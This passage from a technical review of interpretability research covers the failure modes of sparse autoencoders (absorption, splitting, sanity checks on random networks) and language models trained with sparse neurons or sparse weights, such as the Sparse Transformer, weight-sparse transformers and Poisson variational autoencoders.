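This resembles the rule about missing combinations that Dorrell and colleagues found for energy-saving networks. The important failure for dictionaries is in the last row. Every labrador is a dog, so an optimal dictionary cannot have both a unit for all dogs and a unit for labradors. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so meeting it does not prove that a feature is real.

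Trained SAEs seem to satisfy this condition. Among some 3,700 units of an SAE for GPT-2, Dorrell found no violations in 14 million ordered pairs on the kind of text used for training, but did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. Units that fit one body of text can therefore fit another poorly, and anyone applying a sparse model to new data would have to recheck its labels.

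### Missing general features

Dictionaries represent such hierarchies in two ways. One is *absorption*, in which the general unit is inactive whenever a more specific unit is active. Suppose one unit represents words beginning with S and another represents the word "short". The two features have perpendicular directions and strength 1. Both units should be active on the word "short". But the specific unit's element can include some of the general feature without harming the reconstruction, because "short" always begins with S.

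| Share of the general feature taken over | General unit on "short" | Specific unit on "short" | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| half | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| all | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The reconstruction is perfect in every row, and the penalty falls with each row. A frequent combination got its own element earlier for the same reason. Chanin and colleagues, whose analysis Shi and colleagues summarize, found this effect, called absorption, in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. A unit for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", but a unit for that word did. Switching off the "short" unit reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 on the model's logarithmic scale, while no other unit changed it by as much as 0.5. Across many SAEs, average absorption rates reached about 35 per cent, though the rates come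 from a single spelling task and depend on thresholds that the researchers set by hand.

*Splitting* happens when a larger dictionary has several specific units in place of one general unit in a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues saw a unit for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into units for its digits, its letters and base64 that encodes ordinary text. Such a split might reveal finer categories in the model, but it can also happen where there are none. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues in which the data had only two clusters, yet a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed elements had a lower loss than the best two-element dictionary for every penalty weight up to about 7.

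Splitting can continue until the dictionary has one element for every distinct input, because a single element pointing straight at an input needs less activity than two that share it. Dorrell shows that, with enough elements, the optimal dictionary therefore has one for each direction in which data lie, measured from the constant pattern b. Suppose there are 1,000 on-off features and every input contains exactly two. The features form 499,500 pairs, and with enough elements and a weak penalty, the best dictionary has an element for each pair and none for any single feature.

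Dictionaries that are too small have the opposite fault, which Chanin and colleagues call *hedging*. When there are fewer units than features, merging correlated features into one unit lowers the reconstruction error. The number of units therefore determines how broad or narrow each unit's meaning is, and minimizing the loss does not establish a correct number.

All of this follows from the objective. The absorption example has as many dimensions as features and no previously trained network to interpret, so superposition and fitting after training can't be the cause. A cortex-like model with the same reconstruction error and sparsity penalty would tend to develop the same problems, though its other objectives might counteract this. As the model grew, its units would tend to become more specific, which is better than responding to unrelated things. But someone looking for one unit that means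 "dog" might find units for forty breeds and another for "other dogs".

Changing the training objective can help with absorption. A *Matryoshka* SAE has to reconstruct its input with a small set of elements, then with a larger set that includes the small one, and so on, so the smallest set has to remain general. In a comparison of more than 200 SAEs that Shi and colleagues review, increasing the number of elements from about 4,000 to 65,000 worsened absorption in every design except the Matryoshka SAE. However, the designer imposes the hierarchy, so finding it in the units does not show that the data or the model has one.

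Variables that are rarely zero, such as position, cause less trouble. Dorrell proves that if the data vary along a single dimension, an optimal non-negative dictionary needs at most two elements, pointing in opposite directions. In a cortex-like model, one unit might represent how far an object is to the left of its usual place and another how far it is to the right, and a person could easily interpret both.

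### Different runs and different sizes

Retraining the same SAE from different random starting weights can produce different elements, and the amount of change depends on the method. Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs of 3,072 elements and found that 94 per cent of the elements in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that TopK SAEs are much more sensitive to the starting weights. In experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), the elements that recurred in every run carried most of the useful signal. The unstable elements mostly responded to rare details of spelling or format, and together they covered much the same directions in each run.

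Leask and colleagues also asked whether any dictionary is canonical, meaning that its elements are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They moved elements from a large SAE into a smaller one. Adding all the elements that had no close match in the smaller SAE reduced its error by about 10 per cent, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. They then fitted a second SAE of 2,304 elements to the 49,152 elements of a large one. Combining about four of the second SAE's elements, on average, approximated each original element and explained 55 per cent of the variance. Many of the large dictionary's elements therefore seem to be compounds. However, the test covered only the directions of the elements and did not establish that the language model uses the parts separately.

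The sparse coding objective allows many solutions, so two cortex-like models trained from different starting weights could also end up with different units. This would be much less damaging than it is for SAEs. When two SAEs give different descriptions of the same network, at least one of the descriptions may be wrong. Two cortex-like models with different units are different networks, and each computes with its own units, so the difference would not make the labels for either model false. Labelling would take more work, because labels would not carry over from one model to the other.

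### Good scores without a trained network

SAEs that give meaningful results for a trained network should do noticeably worse on an untrained one. Heap and colleagues tested this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted SAEs to the activity of the trained models and of versions with random weights, then had a language model describe 100 units from each SAE. A language model then used each description to judge whether the right tokens were marked as activating the unit. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest.

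The likely reason is that text is already sparse. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare, and even a random network turns it into a distinctive pattern of activity that an SAE can detect. Heap and colleagues found that units from the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens in both early and late layers, whereas units from the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers. The SAEs therefore did pick up something that training had added, but the scores did not reflect it, and Heap and colleagues claim no more than this.

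Chess gives a clearer result, because the state of the board is known exactly. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs fitted to a transformer trained on game records. The best of them scored 0.85 out of 1 for reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for SAEs on a random transformer, but linear readouts trained on labelled positions scored 0.98.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and restricted the SAE instead. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of 73,728 elements in 2,304 dimensions. In their mildest restriction, each element started in a random direction and had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with that direction. They also tried freezing all the elements in random directions, and freezing the encoder's weights. One of their measures, the *AutoInterp score*, is how accurately a language model can use a written description of a unit to tell inputs that activate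 the unit from inputs that do not. They summarize the results as follows.

| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted to random values |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| AutoInterp score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one unit | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These near-ties are weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than they seem, because the mildly restricted dictionaries could still learn a good deal about the network. A cosine limit of 0.8 lets an element turn by up to 37°, which is a lot in 2,304 dimensions. Among 73,728 random directions, the closest to any given feature would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with it. Training within the limit could raise that cosine to about 0.67.

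Harsher restrictions reduce performance more. With frozen elements, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, although detection from one unit barely declined. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of units had an AutoInterp score above 0.7. Shi and colleagues report that frozen elements also did markedly worse in a test by Makelov and colleagues, which required changing how GPT-2 completes a sentence by editing a few units. Korznikov and colleagues criticise the evaluations rather than SAEs in general, and their results support this narrower criticism.

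Because a sparse autoencoder is fitted after the network is trained, its dictionary elements may not belong to the network. A built-in dictionary would avoid this doubt, but the scores could be just as uninformative about it. If researchers reported an AutoInterp score of 0.9 for the units of a cortex-like model, they would still need to score the same model before training, because the untrained units might score nearly as well by detecting single words or simple textures.

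Fitting a sparse autoencoder after training also leaves part of the network's activity unexplained. Shi and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance in one layer of Gemma 2 9B as 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of elements)^−0.317. By that formula, going from about 16,000 elements to a million reduces the share from 31 to 22 per cent, and no number of elements brings it below 18.6 per cent, though that limit is an extrapolation. The network still uses the unexplained part, since Marks and colleagues found that removing it from the residual stream severely disrupted the circuits they were studying. If a model passes only its sparse activities to the next layer, whatever the code misses cannot affect later layers, though losing it may reduce performance.

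### Detecting, steering and editing

The practical tests compare SAEs with simpler tools. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE units in conditions where a good set of concepts ought to help, such as few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. According to Shi and colleagues, these classifiers did worse on average than logistic regression on the raw activity in every condition, though they did better on some datasets. Wu and colleagues tried to steer models towards 500 concepts, and scored the output on whether it was fluent, followed the instruction and contained the concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, adding the average difference in activity between texts with and without the concept scored 0.239, and steering with SAE units scored 0.165.

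The steering result came partly from choosing the wrong units. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select them, SAE steering came close to a fine-tuned reference model, though it was still worse than prompting. The comparisons also favour methods that start from a named concept and examples of it. They do not measure an SAE's ability to suggest concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

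A cortex-like model would probably share SAEs' weakness at detecting named concepts, because its training doesn't specify which concepts people will later ask about. Absorption would also leave gaps in its general units. Editing a model by switching off units is more promising. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize professions from text in which gender predicted the answer perfectly. One person inspected the 67 SAE units that mattered most in Pythia-70M and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the lowest accuracy for any group rose from 24 to 76 per cent, while switching off the same number of random units left it at 24. On Gemma-2-2B, the same procedure raised it only from 18 to 50 per cent. The labels were accurate enough to be useful in both models, but the person had to know in advance that gender was the problem.

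## Language models trained to be sparse, 2024 to 2026

Switching off a unit is simpler when the unit is part of the model itself. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model whose own neurons are meant to be readable. All three had worked on *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, and they wanted a network with known units for testing sparse autoencoders. Their model also challenges the 2023 finding by Bricken and colleagues that neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time.

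### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward layers, which contain the neurons and work on each position separately. In the Sparse Transformer, the output of a feed-forward layer is

V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where x is the residual stream at one position, a list of 256 numbers. TopK keeps only the K largest activities, as in a TopK SAE. Each neuron has an input vector (a row of V_in), which determines when it is active, and an output vector (a column of V_out), which it adds to the stream.

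The main model has five layers of 8,192 neurons, with K = 8, so an average neuron is active on about one token in a thousand. It learned to predict the next token in TinyStories, a corpus of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Korznikov and colleagues also trained 34 other models with different widths and values of K, including some with no limit on active neurons. If M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256, the losses roughly follow

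loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

Doubling a model's width lowers the loss by 2.6 per cent, and doubling the number of active neurons lowers it by 1 per cent. Reducing the active neurons from 64 to eight therefore doesn't raise the loss if the model is also made about 2.3 times as wide. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that models may be able to be very sparse without performing worse.

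The main model compares less favourably with unrestricted models. It needs 8,192 neurons per layer, eight times as many as a dense model with the same loss. It also has to compute the input to all of them before it can pick the top eight. Even if it skipped the output of every silent neuron, each feed-forward layer would need about four times as many multiplications as one in the dense model.

Widening the model also leaves more of its neurons unused. A neuron that never reaches the top eight gets no training signal, so Korznikov and colleagues gave almost inactive neurons new random weights every 1,000 steps. Even so, 3.5 per cent of the main model's neurons were dead, meaning active on fewer than one token in a million. In a model twice as wide, the share was 22.9 per cent, so doubling the width added 8,192 neurons per layer but only about 4,700 live ones.

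### What the neurons respond to

Korznikov and colleagues measured AutoInterp scores for 100 random neurons from each model. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, wrote a description of each neuron and tested it on 20 new examples. Half of the examples activated the neuron, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | AutoInterp score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
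| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

Little of the improvement comes from width alone, so most of it must come from limiting the number of active neurons. The gain is much larger than that from softmax linear units in 2022, although the measures differ.

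Neurons could still have more than one meaning at a score of 0.866. A description would score about that if it never wrongly included a silent example but missed 27 per cent of the active ones because the neuron had a second meaning. The score would be the same if 73 per cent of the neurons had perfect descriptions and the rest had useless ones. The test also draws active examples in proportion to the strength of activity, so a second meaning that activates the neuron only weakly would barely affect the result.

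Korznikov and colleagues also show what activates 20 random neurons at full, half and a tenth of peak strength, which gives some evidence about weak activity. One neuron responds most to "lesson" in phrases such as "learned a hard lesson", and at its weakest to "that" in "learned that". Their label for another neuron, the colon or dash before a surprising object, is too narrow. At half strength the neuron responds to "a" in "something strange - a broken wheel", and at a tenth to "it" in a sentence about a flickering light that frightens a girl. "Something surprising is being described" would cover most of these examples. In the toy networks of 2022, by contrast, weak activity in a unit could indicate completely unrelated features.

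The table has no untrained sparse model, a control needed because of Heap and colleagues' results on random networks. Korznikov and colleagues also scored only one sparse model, so they do not show whether neurons become more or less readable as the network widens. They have released all 35 models, so this would be fairly easy to check.

### Circuits of a dozen neurons

The model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 as the next word after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Korznikov and colleagues looked for a *circuit*, a small set of neurons that could produce this answer with all the other neurons switched off. Eleven neurons kept over 95 per cent of the probability. Some respond to words in the prompt, one responds to the character's hunger, and others directly raise the probability of verbs or of "eat". Setting the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat"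 much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the search for 15 other prompts. For 15 of the 16 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep 95 per cent of the probability, with a median of 12. The model has only 40 active neurons at each token, so this is a smaller reduction than it seems. They give no comparable figure for a dense model.

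A circuit can also be sufficient without being necessary. For a prompt that ends with a girl looking in the "mirror", three neurons alone kept 96 per cent of that word's probability, but removing them from the full model still left 90 per cent. The model evidently has other ways of producing the word, and anyone who wanted to stop it from giving this answer would have to find those too.

### Known neurons as a test for SAEs

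Because the neurons were known, Korznikov and colleagues could check whether an SAE finds the vectors that the network actually uses, which is impossible to check in an ordinary language model. They fitted an SAE with 8,192 elements, eight active at a time, to the output of the middle layer. Every output is a sum of at most eight of the layer's 8,192 output vectors, so the SAE was capable of learning a perfect dictionary.

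They also fitted a *transcoder*, which resembles an SAE but is trained to predict the layer's output from its input. For each neuron, they then found the dictionary element closest to its output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.465 (about 62°) for the SAE and 0.709 (about 45°) for the transcoder. Random directions would give about 0.24. Even the transcoder's average is below the 0.8 that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* required.

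The SAE still reconstructed the layer's output with an error of 3.8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the transcoder. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct a layer well even when most of its elements point in directions far from the network's own. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE can use any directions that help reconstruction, whereas a transcoder must also learn which inputs activate which neurons. The transcoder has the same design as the layer it imitates, which could give it an unfair advantage, but it still did better than the SAE when they changed the number of active elements or used a Matryoshka design.

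The averages count every neuron equally, including dead neurons and those active on very few tokens, even though learning these would do little to lower an SAE's training loss. The neurons that matter most to the output may have closer matches. Even so, this is better evidence for building a dictionary into a model than any comparison of AutoInterp scores, because the right answer was known.

### Squeezing a sparse layer into a dense one

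In the second test, Korznikov and colleagues reversed the direction and trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse middle layer, which has eight times as many. The dense layer's error was 7.8 per cent. To see how it represented the sparse neurons, they measured the average activity of each dense neuron when a given sparse neuron was active, and vice versa. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the activity that accompanied one sparse neuron, while about 150 sparse neurons accounted for the same share of the activity that accompanied one dense neuron.

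The four sparse neurons that most influenced one dense neuron had nothing obvious in common. They responded to "own", "they", "together" and "upon", and promoted different kinds of words. Sparse neurons that were often active together tended to share dense neurons. In the toy networks, by contrast, features could share units with little interference when they seldom occurred together, so the toy model does not fully describe how a real layer behaves under compression.

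The dense layer became polysemantic even though it was trained with squared error, which lacks cross-entropy's preference for mixed neurons. But it was narrower than the sparse layer and had no limit on active neurons, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences. The dense language model with 8,192 neurons per layer scored low, which suggests that the missing limit was at least partly responsible.

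### Why the 2023 result may not apply

Both groups trained their models to predict the next token, so the objective does not explain the difference. The difference may arise because eight active neurons can represent features in combination, which a single active neuron can't. In the earlier example, 100 units had to represent 1,000 mutually exclusive features with only one unit active at a time, so the best solution was for each unit to represent ten. With two units active, there are 4,950 possible pairs, so every feature can have its own pair and merging features has no benefit.

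The data then determines whether the units are readable. If the 1,000 features are combinations of 50 characters and 20 actions, 70 units can represent them all, and each unit stands for one character or one action. If the features have no such structure, each feature gets an arbitrary pair of units, and each of the 100 units takes part in about 20 unrelated features. There are about 5 × 10^26 ways to choose eight neurons out of 8,192, so the Sparse Transformer has plenty of codes. Its neurons seem readable because stories have characters, actions and grammar that recur in different combinations.

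The training corpus may matter just as much. Children's stories with simple words and stock endings contain far fewer useful features than the internet, so 8,192 neurons per layer could be nearly enough for them. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their neurons mostly capture surface patterns, characters' states and simple story conventions, and that a model this small cannot represent abstract reasoning or much world knowledge.

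The two groups may also disagree less than they seem to. A score of 0.866 allows some mixing, and some neurons with that kind of mixing might have counted as polysemantic in 2023. The 2026 experiments never set the limit below eight active units, so the 2023 finding about a single active unit still stands. A Sparse Transformer with K = 1, and another with K = 8 trained on varied text, would show how much each cause contributes to the difference.

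### Superposition in the residual stream

Even if every neuron had one meaning, the Sparse Transformer would still contain superposition. Each layer has 8,192 output vectors in a residual stream of 256 dimensions, which has room for only 256 perpendicular directions. The typical (root-mean-square) cosine between two of these vectors is therefore at least 0.06.

This overlap is harmless when few neurons are active. If eight neurons write to the stream with equal strength, measuring one of them also picks up traces of the other seven, typically causing an error of about 16 per cent of the signal. By the end of the network, 40 neurons have written to the same position, and the error would be about 39 per cent if their directions were unrelated. A threshold such as TopK can filter out errors of this size most of the time.

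Because of the overlap, labels for neurons do not explain the stream between them. Attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that copy information between positions, read directly from that stream. In the example about Jack, the feed-forward layers cannot carry the information that he is hungry from an early word to the last one, so attention has to do it. The 11-neuron circuit leaves attention intact and does not explain this step.

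A cortex-like model could avoid mixing signals between layers if each layer passed its sparse activity directly to the next. But connecting two layers of 8,192 neurons directly takes 67 million weights, while connecting them through a 256-dimensional stream takes about 4 million. Isely and colleagues' scheme for sending compressed messages between cortical areas saves connections in the same way, and it also leaves mixed signals in the channel.

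### Sparse weights

Limiting a model's connections instead of its activity can make the stream itself easier to read. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the two kinds of sparse training as separate approaches in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The main work on sparse connections is OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, in which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code with as few as one in a thousand weights nonzero.

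Limiting the number of connections helps because turning the axes can increase the number a neuron needs. A neuron that reads only the first of two channels in the stream has weights of 1 and 0. If the network turned those two axes by 45°, the same neuron would need weights of 0.71 on both channels, or two connections instead of one. A limit on connections therefore favors putting features on individual channels, while ordinary training favors neither arrangement. Gao and colleagues found that activity in the stream became more sharply peaked around zero as they removed weights, although nothing in the training directly required this.

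After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. They also kept only a quarter of the activities at each point, a much milder limit than in the Sparse Transformer. They then wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. At the same overall loss, circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model.

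The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, and an attention head copies its value to the end of the string. This second neuron resembles the unit that carries A minus B, but "type of quotation mark" describes it completely, because a mark can't be both single and double.

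Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two nested ones. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list would dilute the average, and predicted that the model would then close too few brackets. The model did so, as did dense models of similar ability. Because they used their account of the circuit to predict behaviour in cases it had not been fitted to, the result meets the highest of the six standards that Shi and colleagues set for claims about features. Few results on SAE units have been tested this strongly.

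Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study closely because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of work. Some neurons and channels in the string circuit responded to a single thing across all the training text, but others did not. In harder tasks, the model often spread a concept over several parts that also had other functions. The circuits also fail some strict tests of whether they reflect the model's real computation. For example, swapping two activity values that supposedly mean the same thing can change the answer.

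### The cost of sparse weights, and what happens with size

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Inefficient software causes part of this gap, but Gao and colleagues think most of it is unavoidable. Graphics processors multiply large solid blocks of numbers very quickly and lose that advantage when nonzero weights are scattered among zeros. The researchers do not expect weight-sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

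When the researchers enlarged the model but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, it predicted code better and its circuits became smaller. The larger model was also sparser, with fewer connections per neuron. Removing weights from a model of fixed size also made its circuits smaller, but made its predictions worse. Beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, they found it hard to keep the model interpretable.

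When sparse weights were combined with sparse activity, some restriction on activity improved the balance between prediction and circuit size, but a stronger one worsened it. Sparse weights also let more units be active at once before features began to mix. A cortex-like model with sparse connections might therefore need less sparse activity than the Sparse Transformer, though Gao and colleagues tested the combination only on small models of code.

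### Reading one weight at a time

A small circuit explains one task, but its connections may do something else on other inputs. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore examined single weights over ordinary text. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write short programs to identify those places, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". A program passed if restoring the weight only at the places it identified undid at least three quarters of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most a quarter.

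They counted a weight as interpretable only if its program held up reliably on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Nonzero weights that pass |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on short stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

The comparison between the two story models is the fairest because they have the same architecture, and it shows a roughly sixfold difference. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed. Most weights still failed, though some may have failed because the programs could only check nearby words. For instance, a weight that matters whenever the text is about a person would have no suitable program.

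One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, but its nine input weights have separate roles, including single digits, two-digit numbers and three-digit numbers. These roles are related, so the neuron is not polysemantic, but the label "numbers" leaves out distinctions that the model can make. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim caution that their programs identify when a weight matters but not what it computes.

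### Experts with one neuron each

The Sparse Transformer spends most of its feed-forward computation on finding out which neurons to use. Mixture-of-experts models reduce this cost with a small *gating network*, which chooses the blocks of neurons (experts) to run. In 2024 Xu Owen He shrank each expert to one neuron. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, simplified this design further, so that the layer computes

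Σ gᵢ (uᵢ · x) vᵢ

over the chosen neurons. Here uᵢ and vᵢ are the input and output vectors of neuron i, and gᵢ is the weight that the gating network gives it. Each of the layer's parallel channels chooses eight neurons.

The gating network arranges the neurons in a grid and scores the rows and columns instead of each neuron, so a million neurons need only 2,000 scores. Schug's largest models use less than 0.1 per cent of their feed-forward parameters on each token. For each of the four amounts of training computation tested, counted in arithmetic operations, they predicted text better than models with ordinary feed-forward layers. Current hardware runs dense computation more efficiently, so the saving in actual time may be smaller. The design is close to Elhage and colleagues' 2022 idea of doing computation only for active units.

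There is much less evidence that the neurons are readable. Schug compared whole patterns of chosen neurons in a four-layer model trained on TinyStories. The pattern for "dog" resembled those for other animals, and the pattern for one character's name resembled those for other names. In sentences such as "The turtle was slow", replacing one noun's pattern with another's moved the prediction only moderately towards the second noun's adjective.

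Schug did not test whether individual neurons have one meaning, and similar words would produce similar patterns even in a network of polysemantic neurons. To interpret a neuron, a person would have to explain both why the gating network chooses it and what uᵢ · x measures, which can be positive or negative. For larger experts, Schug cites work by Herbst and colleagues in which neurons became less polysemantic as the models activated a smaller share of their experts. Korznikov and colleagues cite another study as showing that the active units still have several meanings. Both can be true, since neurons can become less polysemantic and still have more than one meaning.

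### Sparse circuits in an ordinary model

Sparse training would matter less if ordinary neurons were already a good basis for reading a model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are a better basis than most researchers had assumed. Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE units usually measured a feed-forward layer's output after it had been mixed into the residual stream, where single coordinates have no special meaning. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons themselves, before this mixing, which made circuits about 100 times smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open language model.

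The test task was making verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". With a more accurate way of estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference between verb forms almost perfectly. Circuits made of SAE units were similar in size but, unlike the neurons, left some of the model's activity unexplained.

They also traced a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons. They chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activity of one neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital for most of 50 similar questions.

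These results show that a few neurons can control an answer, but not that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron that responded to both Texas and chess openings would seem to respond only to Texas if the test contained only questions about capitals. Choosing 23 of the 257 neurons by their descriptions also favours neurons that are easy to interpret. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

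The results therefore don't conflict with the low scores of dense neurons on TinyStories, but they make small circuits weaker evidence for sparse training. Gao and colleagues compared their sparse circuits with those of a dense model and found a large difference, while Korznikov and colleagues reported only sparse circuits. To show that a sparse model's neurons are more meaningful than Llama's, researchers would have to draw neurons at random from both models and test descriptions of them on all kinds of text.

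## Sparse brain-like models and the effect of scale, 2023 to 2026

The Sparse Transformer has a preset limit on how many of its neurons can be active at once. Some models that are closer to the brain have no such limit, and their activity becomes sparse because the input is noisy, the units spike, or the units' activity cannot be negative. Researchers have measured how sparse these models are and have found some units and connections with clear meanings. There is much less evidence on whether the units would stay readable in a larger model, and arithmetic is the best guide to that for now.

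### Sparse activity from noise

*Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) trained networks on inputs with added random noise and found that the noise implicitly adds three terms to the loss. These terms make neurons fire sparsely and specialize in the features with the highest variance. Networks trained to reconstruct noisy versions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, developed receptive fields like those of biological neurons. The group included Olshausen, and Bricken was also the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity* later that year.

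In a simple case, noise acts as a penalty on the number of active units. Suppose the dictionary elements are perpendicular and have length 1, and the noise has variance s² in every direction. An active unit copies the noise along its element into the reconstruction, which adds s² to the squared error however strongly the unit fires. A silent unit copies no noise but omits the image's component along its element, which adds a² if the true activity is a. The network therefore does best when a unit is active only if a is larger than s.

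Like other sparsity penalties, this one favours representing a frequent combination of two causes with a single unit, because one active unit passes on half as much noise as two. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that noisy training could make models more interpretable.

### Sparse activity from spikes

In a *variational autoencoder*, an encoder turns each input into a probability distribution over codes, and a decoder reconstructs the input from a code drawn at random from that distribution. The codes are usually Gaussian. Vafaii, Galor and Yates (2024), in *Poisson Variational Autoencoder*, used spike counts instead. Each unit has a baseline firing rate r, which training adjusts, and the encoder multiplies r by a factor g for each image. The spike count then follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur at random at a given average rate. Training minimizes

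average of ‖x − x̂‖² + β Σ rᵢ f(gᵢ), where f(g) = 1 − g + g ln g

The second term measures how much information the spikes carry beyond the baseline, and β sets its weight. The function f is 0 when the image leaves the rate unchanged, 0.39 when it doubles the rate, 14 when it multiplies the rate by ten, and 1 when it silences the unit. Because r multiplies f, quiet units add little to the term. The term is part of the standard objective for variational autoencoders and was not added to make activity sparse, but it penalizes firing when the codes are Poisson.

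With a linear decoder, firing is also penalized through the reconstruction error. A Poisson count's variance equals its mean, so a unit with rate λ and dictionary element d adds λ‖d‖² to the expected squared error. This term is close to the absolute-value penalty in ordinary sparse coding.

Vafaii and colleagues trained 512 units on 16 × 16 pixel patches from 101 natural images. The dictionary elements looked like the edges that sparse coding learns, and average lifetime sparseness was 0.94, compared with 0.91 for the locally competitive algorithm (LCA). About 2 per cent of the units were dead, against about 80 per cent in the Gaussian version. But a version with a linear encoder had 46 per cent dead units on handwritten digits.

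At similar sparseness, LCA reconstructed the images much better. When Vafaii and colleagues ran LCA with the Poisson model's dictionary, most of this difference disappeared, so the weakness lay in the single-pass encoder. They removed the encoder in a later model, which Vafaii, Galor and Yates (2024) describe in *Brain-like Variational Inference*. Each unit has an internal state u, fires at the rate exp(u), and updates its state at every step by

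change in uᵢ = dᵢ·(x − x̂)

where x̂ is the reconstruction from the latest spikes. Units with overlapping elements therefore compete, as in LCA. The table compares this model with two that use the same kind of inference but Gaussian codes. All three have 512 units.

| Model | Variance explained | Silent units | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 83% | 77% | edges |
| Gaussian, negative values set to zero | 82% | 58% | small spots |
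| Gaussian | 87% | 0% | no clear structure |

Across many settings, the Poisson model and LCA were statistically indistinguishable in how well they combined accuracy with sparseness. The middle row shows that banning negative activity is not enough to produce edge-like elements here. In *Metabolic cost of information processing in Poisson variational autoencoders*, a follow-up to the first model, Vafaii and Yates (2026) found that raising β steadily reduced spiking in the Poisson version but had no effect on a rectified Gaussian version.

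These results support the claim that Poisson spikes can replace an explicit sparsity term, but they are weaker evidence that each unit means one thing. With 23 per cent of 512 units active, a reader would still have to combine about 118 edge labels at each step. Vafaii and colleagues left hierarchical versions, which might represent objects, to future work. All three papers also come from the same small group, but it has released the code and trained models for both 2024 versions, so other laboratories can test them.

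### The currency synapse in Dragon Hatchling

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that resembles the brain in a different way. Its neurons have zero or positive activity, and its short-term memory is in the connections between them. As the model reads, when activity in one neuron leads another to fire, the synapse between them strengthens by the product of the two activities. This kind of change is called *Hebbian* learning.

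The model learns to predict text and has no sparsity term in its objective, yet only about 5 per cent of its neurons are active at a time. Fewer are active when the input is predictable. In a test with 65,536 neurons and repeated strings of letters, 4 to 7.5 per cent of the neurons in one layer were active while the model memorized a string, and about 2.5 per cent while the string repeated. Kosowski and colleagues at the company Pathway report that versions with 10 million to a billion parameters predict text about as well as GPT-2-style transformers of the same size.

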